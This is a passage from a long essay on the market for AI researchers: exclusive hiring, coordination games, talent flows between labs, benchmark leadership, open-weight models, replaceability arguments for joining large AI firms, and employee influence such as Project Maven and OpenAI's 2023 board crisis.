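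New researchers also graduate every year. After the firm has paid its 71 researchers, the rival needs one more person to reach 30. If ten newcomers arrive, the firm has to pay all ten a premium, which costs another 40, and do the same for the next group. The rival could also raise its offer above 12 or hire abroad. Exclusion would be cheapest in a field where very few people have the necessary skills and newcomers take years to learn them.

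There are also several large AI firms, and each would benefit if another paid to stop a new competitor, so each has a reason to leave the expense to the others. They still compete for the same researchers, so together they might keep a rival too small to compete without any of them intending to. High pay is therefore poor evidence of a plan to exclude anyone. Ramseyer and colleagues list ordinary reasons for exclusive contracts, such as protecting secrets and investments, and think courts should presume such contracts legal. They also emphasise that these contracts shut out competitors only if they cover enough of the market. Dentsply sold three quarters of the false teeth in the United States under exclusive contracts. Ramseyer and colleagues agreed with the trial court that retailers without such contracts left room for competitors, though an appeals court had ruled the other way.

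Conditional promises could make exclusion easier. A firm might offer everyone a small bonus for agreeing to stay, and release them all if fewer than 71 signed. Signing would then look harmless to workers, because it would bind them only if the rival was going to fail anyway. In Ramseyer and colleagues' version, all the buyers might sign such a contract, or the signatures might stop just short of the critical number. The second outcome requires a way to decide who goes without the bonus. Workers could use the same kind of condition to leave together, through an assurance contract.

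Experiments support part of this theory. In *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009), people played the parts of sellers and buyers. When the seller had to offer every buyer the same terms, letting the buyers talk to each other made exclusion less likely and the offers more generous. When the seller could offer different terms to buyers who could talk, it tried to divide them, and exclusion was more likely than under uniform terms. This suggests that discussing a move openly could help a group of researchers a lot, and that targeted premiums would be an effective way for the firm to stop them. But a few buyers in a laboratory can agree on a plan much more easily than hundreds of employees with different mortgages, visas and shareholdings.

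### How a rush can create a shortage

Some people join a large AI firm because they think they will soon lose the chance. If enough people act on that belief, it could come true.

Suppose that 100 researchers want to join a firm that has 90 places to fill over the next two years. A researcher who takes a place now gets a payoff of 8. If she first spends a year finishing her doctorate or trying to start a company, and then gets a place, her payoff is 10. If she never gets a place, it is 2. When there are more applicants than places, the firm chooses among them by lottery.

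| Others who apply now | Average result of applying now | Average result of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9.2 |
| 40 | 8 | 8.7 |
| 60 | 8 | 8 |
| 80 | 8 | 6 |
| 99 | 7.4 | 2 |

If nobody else applies now, a researcher who waits has a 90% chance of a place next year, so waiting is better. If 80 others apply now, they leave ten places for 20 people, so applying now is better. The better choice changes from waiting to applying once more than 60 others apply now. When all 100 apply now, each gets 7.4 on average, compared with 9.2 when all of them wait. The firm still hires 90 people and turns away ten, but the doctorates and new companies never happen.

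Bank runs work in a similar way. A bank can pay a few depositors at any time, but it may fail if all its depositors withdraw their money on the same day because they fear it will fail. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the model has often been used to explain bank runs, and Schelling mentioned them among its uses.

The rush would also hurt the rival lab. People who hurry into a large firm are no longer available to join the rival next year, and those who waited may find that it never reached 30. They would then conclude that the large firms had been the only safe choice. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an essay about competition between countries and companies to build AGI, argues that claims about the enormous prize for winning can drive the race even if they are false, as long as the people deciding whether to race believe them. Similarly, a young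 researcher who is told that this is her last chance could rush into a large firm even if the claim is false, as long as she believes it.

The example's weak point is that it assumes a fixed number of places. Firms such as Anthropic have been growing fast, and a firm that receives more good applications may hire more people. Shares at an early price are more limited than jobs, but their price depends mainly on what investors think the company is worth. Even if there were still plenty of jobs, a rush of applicants could make them less rewarding, because the firm could offer less and still fill them.

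### Telling the two games apart

A low rate of departures fits both a coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma, because people stay at the large firm in both. The failure of someone who leaves alone also fits both. Asking what researchers would do if many of their colleagues had already left would be more useful. In a coordination game, someone who now stays would join a rival that had clearly passed its critical mass, but in a prisoner's dilemma she would still stay. An anonymous survey could ask about this directly, though people might say they would join a hypothetical rival and then not join a real one.

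Better evidence would come from what happens after a group leaves. If expectations keep people in place, more people should follow once the new lab has enough staff, and those who have moved should stay without being forced to. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each person always did better by breaking an agreement to stay out, so a successful group would steadily lose members to the large firm. Real groups also lose members for other reasons, such as quarrels or a failed product, so it matters whether people went back while the new lab was still doing well.

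Another test is whether nonbinding promises change what people do. In the working-paper version of *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier compare the game with equal offers to a stag hunt, a coordination game in which hunters can catch a stag together or a smaller animal alone. The conversations that weakened exclusion did not bind anyone. If researchers only need reassurance that others will leave, a public list of colleagues who intend to go could have a large effect even if nobody has to keep their word. In a prisoner's dilemma, the list should have little effect unless people feel obliged to keep promises that cost them money.

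A sudden wave of resignations would be harder to interpret. It might mean that expectations had changed and a critical mass had formed, but a scandal could also make many people leave at once, even if none of them cared what the others did. Where they went would help distinguish the two explanations. People leaving because of a scandal would probably scatter among many employers, while people who had been waiting for each other would mostly go to the same place.

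The simple coordination story also depends on what the firm pays those who stay. In the example, someone who stays gets 8 even after the rival succeeds, so she would rather have left. But a firm that has just lost 30 researchers may pay much more to keep the other 70. If it paid them 13 once the rival was running, the rival could still survive with exactly 30 people, because each of them would know that it would fail without her. But all 30 would rather be among the 70 who stayed, and nobody else would join. Each researcher would want the rival to exist but want other people to staff it, which is much closer to the free riding in a prisoner's dilemma. Large raises for those who remain after a group departure would therefore count against the coordination story.

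Whether a race to build AGI is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt can depend on what the competitors believe about winning. Each has a reason to continue if it believes that it can win safely while the other holds back. *Why AGI is not like climate change* presents this as a prisoner's dilemma, but concedes that it starts to become a stag hunt if racing makes the winner likely to lose control of what it builds, because winning alone is then no longer better than stopping together. This reasoning does not apply easily to individual researchers, because one researcher's decision to stay away hardly changes the danger, while it may fall a great deal if one of two competitors stops.

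A real workforce probably contains people in both situations. Granovetter objected that treating a crowd as a single prisoner's dilemma assumes everyone in it has the same preferences. Suppose 60 of the 100 researchers would stay at the large firm for the money whatever happened, and the other 40 would leave if enough people came with them. The rival could still open with those 40. If 75 would stay whatever happened, the remaining 25 would be too few to open it, however much they trusted each other.

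## The case that job changes and new rivals keep the market open

A researcher who joins a large AI firm may leave after a few years and take what she has learned to a competitor, or start one herself. If many people do this, the large firms end up training their own rivals, and joining a large firm does less lasting harm than the earlier examples imply.

### Staff who leave with what they know

Silicon Valley is the classic case. In 1957, eight scientists and engineers left William Shockley's semiconductor laboratory in California to found Fairchild Semiconductor. Two of them, Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, left Fairchild in 1968 to found Intel, and other Fairchild employees started many more companies nearby. In *Regional Advantage* (1994), AnnaLee Saxenian, a scholar of regional economies, compared Silicon Valley with the technology companies along Route 128 near Boston. The Boston companies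 did most of their work in-house and prized loyalty, while Californian engineers changed jobs often and shared ideas with friends at competing firms. Saxenian thought these habits helped explain why Silicon Valley recovered from its troubles in the 1980s and Route 128 did not. Ronald Gilson, a law professor, argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-compete agreements did much to encourage these habits.

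Anthropic began much as Intel did. Its founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, and five years later it was earning more than OpenAI.

People who leave can be useful to a competitor because much of what they know is not written down. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), the most sought-after researchers offer judgment about which ideas to pursue, experience running very large experiments, and the ability to recruit other scientists. Some workplaces may teach more of this than others. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) traces the careers of about 1.2 million AI workers at American firms from 2010 to 2023 and singles out flat, lean firms as the ones that spread AI skills.

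Departures could cancel the harm in the earlier example of 100 researchers, where each person who joined a large firm left every researcher 0.3 worse off. Suppose one joiner in 20 later starts a competitor, and having another employer to choose from is worth 6 to every researcher. Each joiner then brings every researcher an average benefit of 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3, which equals the harm. If more than one joiner in 20 started a competitor, the researchers would gain from one another's decisions to join.

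The comparison with Silicon Valley assumes that people who leave their employers can afford to compete. Noyce and Moore started Intel with about $2.5 million. A new AI company may need several hundred times that amount, adjusted for inflation, to train a competitive model.

### Where AI workers moved between 2010 and 2022

The most detailed study of these moves contains evidence for both sides. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a database of about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. They searched job titles and descriptions for 213 AI-related terms, and counted a move whenever someone left a matching job for a different company. They covered listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022, and counted moves from all other jobs for comparison.

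The first two rows below combine the three markets, and the rest are for the United States.

| | AI jobs | Other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hires made by the top tenth of firms, 2010 | 55.8% | about 83% |
| Share of hires made by the top tenth of firms, 2022 | 73.0% | about 83% |
| Attachment exponent | 1.046 | 0.965 |
| Core firms still in the core a year later | 72.6% | 90.5% |
| Other firms that enter the core within a year | 3.6% | 1.1% |

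AI hiring became much more concentrated but was still less concentrated than other hiring at the end of the period. Some of the increase may reflect the growth of the field. When most firms hire only one or two AI workers a year, the top tenth of firms cannot get far ahead of the rest. In Southeast Asia, for example, only eight of the firms hired any AI workers in 2010, and all eight hired the same number.

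The attachment exponent measures how strongly a firm's past hiring predicts its future hiring. Li and colleagues fitted a model in which a firm's chance of making the next hire is proportional to *k*ᵃ, where *k* is the number of AI workers it has hired since 2010 and *a* is the exponent. Suppose one firm has hired 1,000 AI workers and another 100. If *a* is exactly 1, the larger firm is ten times as likely to make the next hire, so their shares tend to stay the same. At 1.046, it is about 11.1 times as likely, and its share tends to grow. At 0.965, the figure for other jobs, it is only 9.2 times as likely, and the smaller firm tends to catch up.

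If the same firms kept hiring forever with an exponent above 1, one of them would eventually make almost every hire, like the winner in Arthur's model. But the estimated exponent, 1.046, is so close to 1 that this would take an extremely long time. After another 1,100 hires between the two firms, the larger one's share of the total would have risen from 90.9% to only about 91.3%. The estimate also does not separate the effect of past hiring from whatever made a firm attractive to begin with. A company that always paid best would have many past hires and many new ones, even if nobody cared where other people worked.

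To test whether the same firms stayed in front, Li and colleagues ranked them by PageRank, which scores a firm highly if it hires many people from other high-scoring firms. The top tenth of firms in each market formed its core. In the United States, over a quarter of the AI core dropped out each year, compared with less than a tenth of the core for other jobs. If firms kept leaving at those rates and none came back, about 20% of the AI core would remain after five years, compared with 61% of the core for other jobs. The share of the AI core that stayed from one year to the next was 66.9% in Europe and only 32.0% in Southeast Asia. Li and colleagues conclude that a small group can take a growing share of AI workers even while its membership changes.

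Turnover in the core counts against the idea that early success in hiring guarantees a firm's place. But the core is far larger than the group of large AI firms. It held about 225 of the 2,255 firms in the American network in 2022, so a firm that slipped from 200th place to 250th would count as turnover. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple, all already giants, were at the very top. Fewer people change jobs in AI than in the rest of the economy, so a handful of hires can also move a firm many places by chance.

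The figures for firms entering the core add little. Because the core always contains a tenth of the firms, other firms have to fill every place that one leaves. The entry rate would stay high even if the core became much harder for new companies to reach, as long as established companies kept moving in and out of it.

Most of the people in the study probably could not train a leading model. JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors were in the American top ten, and its search terms include "fraud detection", "virtual reality" and "semiconductor". The study leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private companies, as well as universities and startups. Its data end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they mostly describe the market before the present boom.

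Li and colleagues also examined whether these moves affect a firm's performance. After accounting for headcount and other differences, they found that when a firm's PageRank score rose by one standard deviation, its market value, including debt, was about 2.3% higher the next year. Firms whose rank jumped sharply were later worth about 10% more than similar firms without such a jump, though their earnings did not clearly improve. Hiring from the right companies may bring in valuable knowledge, but the researchers acknowledge that a company with good prospects might also attract both staff and investors.

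### Who gained staff after 2022

Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that Google DeepMind made 49% of the hires for such jobs across Europe, Africa and the Middle East in 2022–23, but only 18.6% three years later. In the spring of 2023, DeepMind was hiring about 12 people worldwide for each one who left, but by the summer of 2026 it was hiring two.

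DeepMind lost its place as the most popular employer even though it had Google's money and computing power throughout. Rivals' very large pay offers explain some of the departures, but staff also disliked how the work had changed. In 2025, DeepMind began holding back some papers for six months so that competitors could not use them. A former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research laboratory were suddenly asked to build products for Google. Of the 29 people named as authors on the paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, 13 have left. Researchers who can leave this easily have some power over their employers, even if their shares carry few votes.

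Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% joined three other large AI firms, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Earlier figures from the investment firm SignalFire, reported by Fortune (2025), also favoured Anthropic. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI, and the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. If these ratios compare the number of moves in each direction, they exaggerate Anthropic's appeal, because Anthropic was much smaller than DeepMind and had fewer people to lose.

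Several famous researchers made similar moves in 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June, the same week that Noam Shazeer left DeepMind for OpenAI. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him. Axios observes that one or two important hires can attract others, as one would expect from Granovetter's thresholds. But three close colleagues might also have found the same offer attractive for their own reasons.

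These moves make it harder for any one laboratory to keep its methods to itself. They help companies outside the leading group much less, and Karpathy's move took him away from one of them, Eureka Labs, an education company he had left OpenAI to start in 2024. In Observer's *Dario Amodei Hires OpenAI Co-Founder Andrej Karpathy in Major Talent Win* (2026), he explains that "the next few years at the frontier of LLMs will be especially formative". LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT. He plans to return to education in time, but his reason for moving now resembles the belief that the next few years are a last chance to make money, except that his concern is research.

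Other departures look more like the founding of Intel. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on AI systems that learned to play Go and chess, left after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. In August 2026, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three well-known colleagues to start Discovery Loop. Younger companies have also gained ground in hiring. Nolan reports that Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI have benefited most from DeepMind's decline in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and that ByteDance, Sakana AI and Sarvam AI are growing in Asia.

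These figures don't clearly show whether smaller employers as a group are gaining or losing. Zeki counts people at ten companies, so it cannot show how many researchers left universities for industry or went back. Its totals also provide little evidence about scarcity. Anthropic's research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year, OpenAI's by 97% and DeepMind's by 27%. In a field growing this fast, a company can attract a smaller share of new recruits without shrinking.

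### How often the lead changes hands

If job changes spread know-how, no company should be able to keep the best model for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. By June 2026, 17 other models had taken the lead, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, in The Decoder, suggests that GPT-4 may have been unusually far ahead when it appeared and that competition has become much fiercer since.

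A single model typically leads for seven weeks, though, and a company can lead for longer because it often overtakes its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024 and lost it after 96 days to OpenAI's o1, which kept it for another 98, so OpenAI led for more than six months. According to the scores Epoch lists, the lead changed six times between the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, but it passed from one company to another only twice. Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook OpenAI in November, and OpenAI regained the lead 23 days later.

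Some changes at the top are also too small to be good evidence of a new leader. In June 2026, according to ProPakistani, Epoch put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, giving Anthropic its first lead since 2024. But in the scores Epoch used to measure how long each lead had lasted, GPT-5.5 Pro was still ahead, by 161.3 to 161.0. Epoch gives each model an uncertainty range more than ten points wide and revises old scores as it adds new tests.

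The company with the best model does not necessarily have the most customers, so frequent changes at the top of a test ranking do not show that sales move between companies as easily. Anthropic did not lead the index at any time between September 2024 and June 2026, yet its sales grew rapidly, reaching an annual rate of over $30 billion by April 2026, according to Observer.

The stronger evidence for an open market is the number of companies that catch up. By mid-June 2026, ten months after GPT-5 appeared, at least six companies besides OpenAI had a model that scored as high on the index: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and the Chinese startups Moonshot and Z.ai. DeepSeek was less than half a point short. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI were all founded in 2023, so a company can get close to the top within about three years. None of these three has led the index, however, and only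 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear to have done so since 2023.

The order among established companies can change too. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked Meta third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta had spent heavily to attract researchers from other laboratories. This shows that a company can buy its way back towards the front, but few have as much to spend as Meta.

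### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, are public. A startup can build on such a model and adapt it without permission from a large AI firm. If open-weight models are good enough, people who leave a large firm can build useful products without first raising billions to train their own model.

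Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models trailed the best closed models between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the last date on which no closed model had been significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the closed model it was catching up with. The difference in score was about eight points, roughly the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

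The gap between open-weight and closed models is not closing on this measure. Epoch's estimate is four months, compared with its earlier average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch says four months may be too low for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise them more aggressively for public ones. Closed laboratories also don't release some of their most capable models, and Epoch cannot score models that nobody outside has tested. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months.

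A model that trails by half a year can still be very useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that when DeepSeek alarmed investors in January 2025, nobody was using its R1 model for economically valuable work. By August 2026, they thought that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's fortune. If the analysis is right, customers who find Anthropic too expensive can switch to another model, which limits what Anthropic can charge.

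How much a six-month delay matters depends on the task. A company that sorts invoices can use last winter's best model without losing anything. A bank defending itself against attackers who have this month's best model may not want to wait. And if labour-replacing AI arrives soon and gives its first owners an advantage they can build on, even four months could be decisive. Open-weight models offer little reassurance to people who expect this, though those who expect slower change can reasonably see them as the main reason not to worry.

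The supply of such models also depends on companies that could stop publishing them. Alibaba released the weights of its Qwen3-235B model in July 2025. Epoch lists Alibaba's more capable Qwen3.7-Max, from May 2026, as available only through the company's own service. A company can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, but newer models would soon make it outdated.

### Turnover inside a small group

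Almost everything so far is also consistent with a closed market. A few companies could overtake each other every few months and hire each other's staff while the cost of computing power kept everyone else out.

Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion, an unusually large amount for a new company. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend that much on capital projects about every half day in 2026. The comparison is rough, because much of their capacity serves other customers, but it suggests that talented people who leave Google today need a rich backer far more than Intel's founders did. Anthropic found two such backers in Google and Amazon, which share in its success.

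Epoch's estimates of training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, suggest instead that catching up is much cheaper than leading. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took about a fifth as many calculations to train as GPT-4 and scored about 20 points higher. In April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release, DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly matched it with about a seventh of the calculations, though Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. The final training run is only part of the cost, however, because a company also has to pay for staff, failed experiments, and the computing power to serve its customers.

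xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored about the same as OpenAI's o3, which shows that a newcomer can join the leading group. But catching up quickly may take resources that few founders have. Epoch's speculative estimate is that Grok 4 took over 20 times as many calculations to train as GPT-4, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, was already one of the richest people in the world.

Job changes would still help researchers even if they didn't keep the market open. If five large firms compete for the same people, each has to pay them well and offer work they want to do, as DeepMind has learned. The collective loss that would put researchers in a prisoner's dilemma could then be small or absent. Customers would also benefit if the firms competed on price. Citizens might gain much less, because five rich companies can want the same laws even while they compete for staff.

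Better data could settle much of this disagreement. The most direct approach would be an annual count of the companies whose best model is within six months of the leader's, recording when each company was founded, who owns it and who supplies its computing power. If the market is open, independent companies should keep joining the list. If leaders are only changing places, the list should show the same companies in a different order, or new ones owned by companies already on it. INET's count of 14 companies that had surpassed the original GPT-4 within 19 months is a start, but it uses a fixed target that becomes easier to reach every year.

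Another useful study would follow everyone who leaves a leading laboratory, including those who go to universities and private startups, to see where they work five years later. Zeki's figures record only the first move. Someone who leaves DeepMind for a startup looks like evidence of openness, but not if a large firm hires her back in 2028. The study would also need to compare leavers with new recruits, because a startup sector that gains 100 people from the large firms and loses 300 graduates to them is shrinking.

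It would also help to know how much money, and not just computation, it takes to catch up, and whether that amount is rising faster than investors' willingness to provide it. Entry can be expensive in an open market, but a group with a good plan and no ties to the leaders must be able to raise enough to try. The hardest test would be a fall in AI share prices, when outside money is scarce and the firms with the largest cash reserves can keep building. Most of the new companies in these figures have raised money only during a boom.

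## The case for joining: replaceability and influence from inside

Someone who believes that the large AI firms are becoming too powerful might still take a job at one. She might reason that the firm would otherwise hire somebody nearly as good, so refusing would change very little, or that she could steer the firm better as an employee than as an outside critic. Each argument weakens the other, because the firm has little reason to listen to her objections if it can easily replace her, and it gains a lot from hiring her if it can't.

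### What changes when one person refuses

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a person declined the job. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. Many people want such jobs, so if she turned this one down, the charity would hire someone else, who might save nine. Sophie would therefore save only one extra life a week by taking the job.

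MacAskill applied the same reasoning to jobs that seem harmful. An engineer at a petrochemical company makes climate change worse only if the company emits more with her than with the person it would otherwise have hired. If she also gives much of her salary to good causes, the people she appears to harm may be better off because she took the job. He did not extend this defence to careers such as drug dealing or contract killing.

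A fuller calculation also follows the person who missed out. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticised the simple comparison with a single replacement, because the replacement takes another job, displaces someone there, and so starts a chain. Counting only the first link, the effect of taking a job is:

her output − her replacement's output + what the replacement does elsewhere

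For the large AI firms, output can mean how much someone's work widens the firms' lead over smaller rivals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher would widen the lead by 10 at a large firm and the runner-up for the job would widen it by 8. Work at a small rival narrows the lead, so her output there would be −7 and the runner-up's would be −5.

| Where the runner-up goes if she takes the job | Effect compared with her leaving AI | Effect compared with her joining the rival |
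|---|---|---|
| The small rival | 10 − 8 − 5 = −3 | 4 |
| A job outside AI | 10 − 8 + 0 = 2 | 9 |
| Another large firm | 10 − 8 + 8 = 10 | 17 |

If the firm had nobody else to hire, her choice of the large firm over the rival would widen the lead by 17. If a runner-up would take the job were she to decline it, and work for the rival were she to accept, her choice widens the lead by only 4, and her defence is a good one. But if he would instead go to another large firm, filling a post that would otherwise stay empty, her choice again widens the lead by 17, because he works for a large firm whatever she does. The firm that hired her is only 2 better off than it would have been with him, but the large firms as a group gain as much as if she were irreplaceable.

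The leading AI laboratories look for similar people, so the runner-up for a research job at Anthropic may well have an offer from OpenAI.

### When replacements run short

80,000 Hours did much to spread the replaceability argument and later backed away from it. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it apologised for having sometimes presented a misleadingly simple version of the argument, including as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. If someone turns down a job, the employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. The person who gets the offer is also usually the top candidate and may be much better than the next one. Even if her real effect is only half of what it appears to be, she can still do a lot of harm in a very harmful job.

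80,000 Hours now rejects the replaceability argument for AI companies in particular. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024) points to high salaries and fast hiring as signs that these companies are short of talent. Anyone with an offer also has some reason to think she would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful.

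Standard labour economics gives a way to see how much scarcity matters. When one more person becomes willing to do a kind of work, pay falls slightly. Employers hire a little more, and some other workers go elsewhere. The increase in the number of people doing the work is

*D* ÷ (*D* + *S*)

where *D* is the percentage by which employers increase hiring when pay falls by 1%, and *S* is the percentage by which the number of other willing workers drops. If *D* is 1 and *S* is 4, each person who enters adds only a fifth of a worker, because she mostly displaces others. If few people have the skills and most of them would stay even for less money, *S* might be 0.25, and she would add four fifths of a worker. The claim that refusing changes nothing therefore needs a large supply of people who move in and out of the field as pay changes.

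Whether capable replacements are available probably depends on the job. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist recalls an accomplished AI technologist telling him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though he adds that the number has since grown. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown so fast that the company must be finding many capable people. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay by someone about to join a safety team, reports that such teams have more applicants than places, but that it is unclear how much worse the next candidate would be.

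The defence also weakens when many people rely on it. Suppose a firm has 100 posts and 110 equally good candidates. If one candidate refuses, the firm still fills every post, so her refusal makes no difference. If 50 refuse, only 60 candidates are left and 40 posts stay empty. Yet each of the 50 could truthfully have said that the firm would replace her if she alone refused.

That does not show that any one of them should refuse, because she does not control what the others decide. But anyone who influences many careers, such as a university department or an advice organisation, has to consider the 40 empty posts. The supply of replacements also depends partly on the argument, since some people are ready to take her place because they believe that someone else would take theirs.

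A post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute, includes a comparison from finance. It cites a Wall Street veteran who thought that everyone in the business of bundling mortgages into securities would have to give away more than they had ever earned to undo the damage. A trader who compared herself only with her replacement could have thought that her share of this harm was tiny and that her donations easily made up for it.

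Some people would refuse to join a large AI firm even if someone else were certain to take the job. 80,000 Hours gives the example that it is not acceptable to shoot someone just because a hitman is about to do it anyway. The comparison is less useful for the concentration of power, because many people disagree about whether ordinary work for a successful company harms anyone.

A better version of the defence rests on how the replacement would differ from the person who turned the job down. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* expresses a preference for AI companies to be staffed by people who care about making AI go well rather than by people seeking status. This gives a worried researcher a reason to join even if the runner-up would do just as much work, but only if she can use her concern to change what the company does.

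### Leaving, speaking up and steering

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation lets them down. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Managers listen more carefully to people who might leave. But when leaving is easy, those who care most about the organisation's quality often go first, and it loses its best critics. Loyalty can help by keeping them there long enough to try to change it.

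Hirschman also saw that staying could become an excuse. During the Vietnam War, officials who doubted American policy seldom resigned in protest. An administration could give such an official the recognised role of dissenter, which eased everyone's conscience and made his objections predictable enough to ignore. As the policy got worse, he could more easily persuade himself that he was needed to prevent something even worse.

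Leaving an organisation also doesn't protect people from it when its actions affect everyone. A customer who stops eating at a bad restaurant no longer has to put up with its food, but a researcher who resigns because her company is building something dangerous is still exposed to the danger if the company builds it. She therefore has more reason than the customer to stay and argue, if arguing can change what the company does.

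The practical case for working inside a large AI company rests largely on access. According to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an outsider who invents a better safety method has to hope that the people building the most important models read about it, are impressed and change their plans. An insider can use far more computing power to test it on unreleased models, and has managers whose job is to argue for her team's work. But important ideas also come from outside. The nonprofit Redwood Research pioneered AI control, an approach to using models safely even if they might be untrustworthy, and the large companies later took it up.

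80,000 Hours sums up its advice on working at large AI companies as "it's complicated". It recommends some jobs in safety research, governance and information security, but thinks that most jobs at these companies mainly help them succeed and speed up AI. It suggests avoiding those unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leadership. In 2023, 80,000 Hours listed the chance to shape a laboratory's approach to governance and security among the main advantages of working there. The revised summary leaves this out and adds a warning that money and social pressure may make it harder to think objectively about risks. 80,000 Hours now says that influence over a company's culture is a possible bonus but probably shouldn't be a big reason to join.

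Others think this is still too favourable. The essay *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* objects that the organisation's job board has advertised jobs that help AI companies grow commercially, including IT support and product engineering, as ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems.

Both sides of this dispute are mainly concerned with catastrophes, and a person who makes a catastrophe less likely may also make her employer more powerful. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. Researchers widely regard it as a safety technique, but it also made models more useful and arguably sped up the field. Customers will also pay more for a model they can trust. A safety researcher's success can therefore widen her company's lead, which may be worth accepting if the danger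 is great enough.

### What staff have won

A venture capitalist writing for Brookings argues that AI researchers "may be the most powerful workforce in modern history". He thinks losing staff could destroy an AI laboratory, and suggests that employees could demand a board seat or a formal council that advises executives. He concedes that leaders still control the budgets, and that when people resign over a company's direction, others take their place.

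In 2018, Google's staff won a clear victory over the company's contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 4,000 employees eventually signed a letter asking Google to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

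This changed Google's conduct but did not make it noticeably less powerful. According to leaked emails, executives had hoped the work might grow to $250 million a year, but even that would have been less than 0.2% of the 2018 revenue of Google's parent company. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including Palantir, so Google was replaceable too. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons.

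OpenAI's employees showed much more power in November 2023. The company's nonprofit board, which had a duty to put humanity's interests before investors', dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter warning that they might leave for Microsoft, which had offered jobs to all of them, unless the whole board resigned and Altman returned. Altman was back within five days, and all but one of the directors who had remained after his dismissal left the board.

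Nearly everyone signed, as coordination theory would predict once people expected their colleagues to leave. The threat worked because no company could replace 700 such people at once, even if it could replace any one of them. But it shifted power from the board, which was meant to restrain the company, back to the company's leader. If the employees had carried out the threat, they would have moved to an even larger firm that already had a big stake in OpenAI. They also had money at risk, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Many may have signed out of loyalty or to save their work, but their demands also protected their wealth.

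People who resigned in protest won less. In the spring of 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people left the company. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power, which the team reportedly never received. After the departures, OpenAI dissolved the team. One of its leaders, Jan Leike, took his expertise to Anthropic, another large AI firm. In February 2026, the economist Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She explained her objections in the New York Times, but the tests went ahead.

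Former employees can be influential elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives the examples of Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo. Leung, a former head of governance at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. Kokotajlo founded a forecasting group and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of very powerful AI. Their work may help governments and the public to restrain AI companies. But OpenAI lost most of its lead because Anthropic's founders left, and they created another large AI firm.

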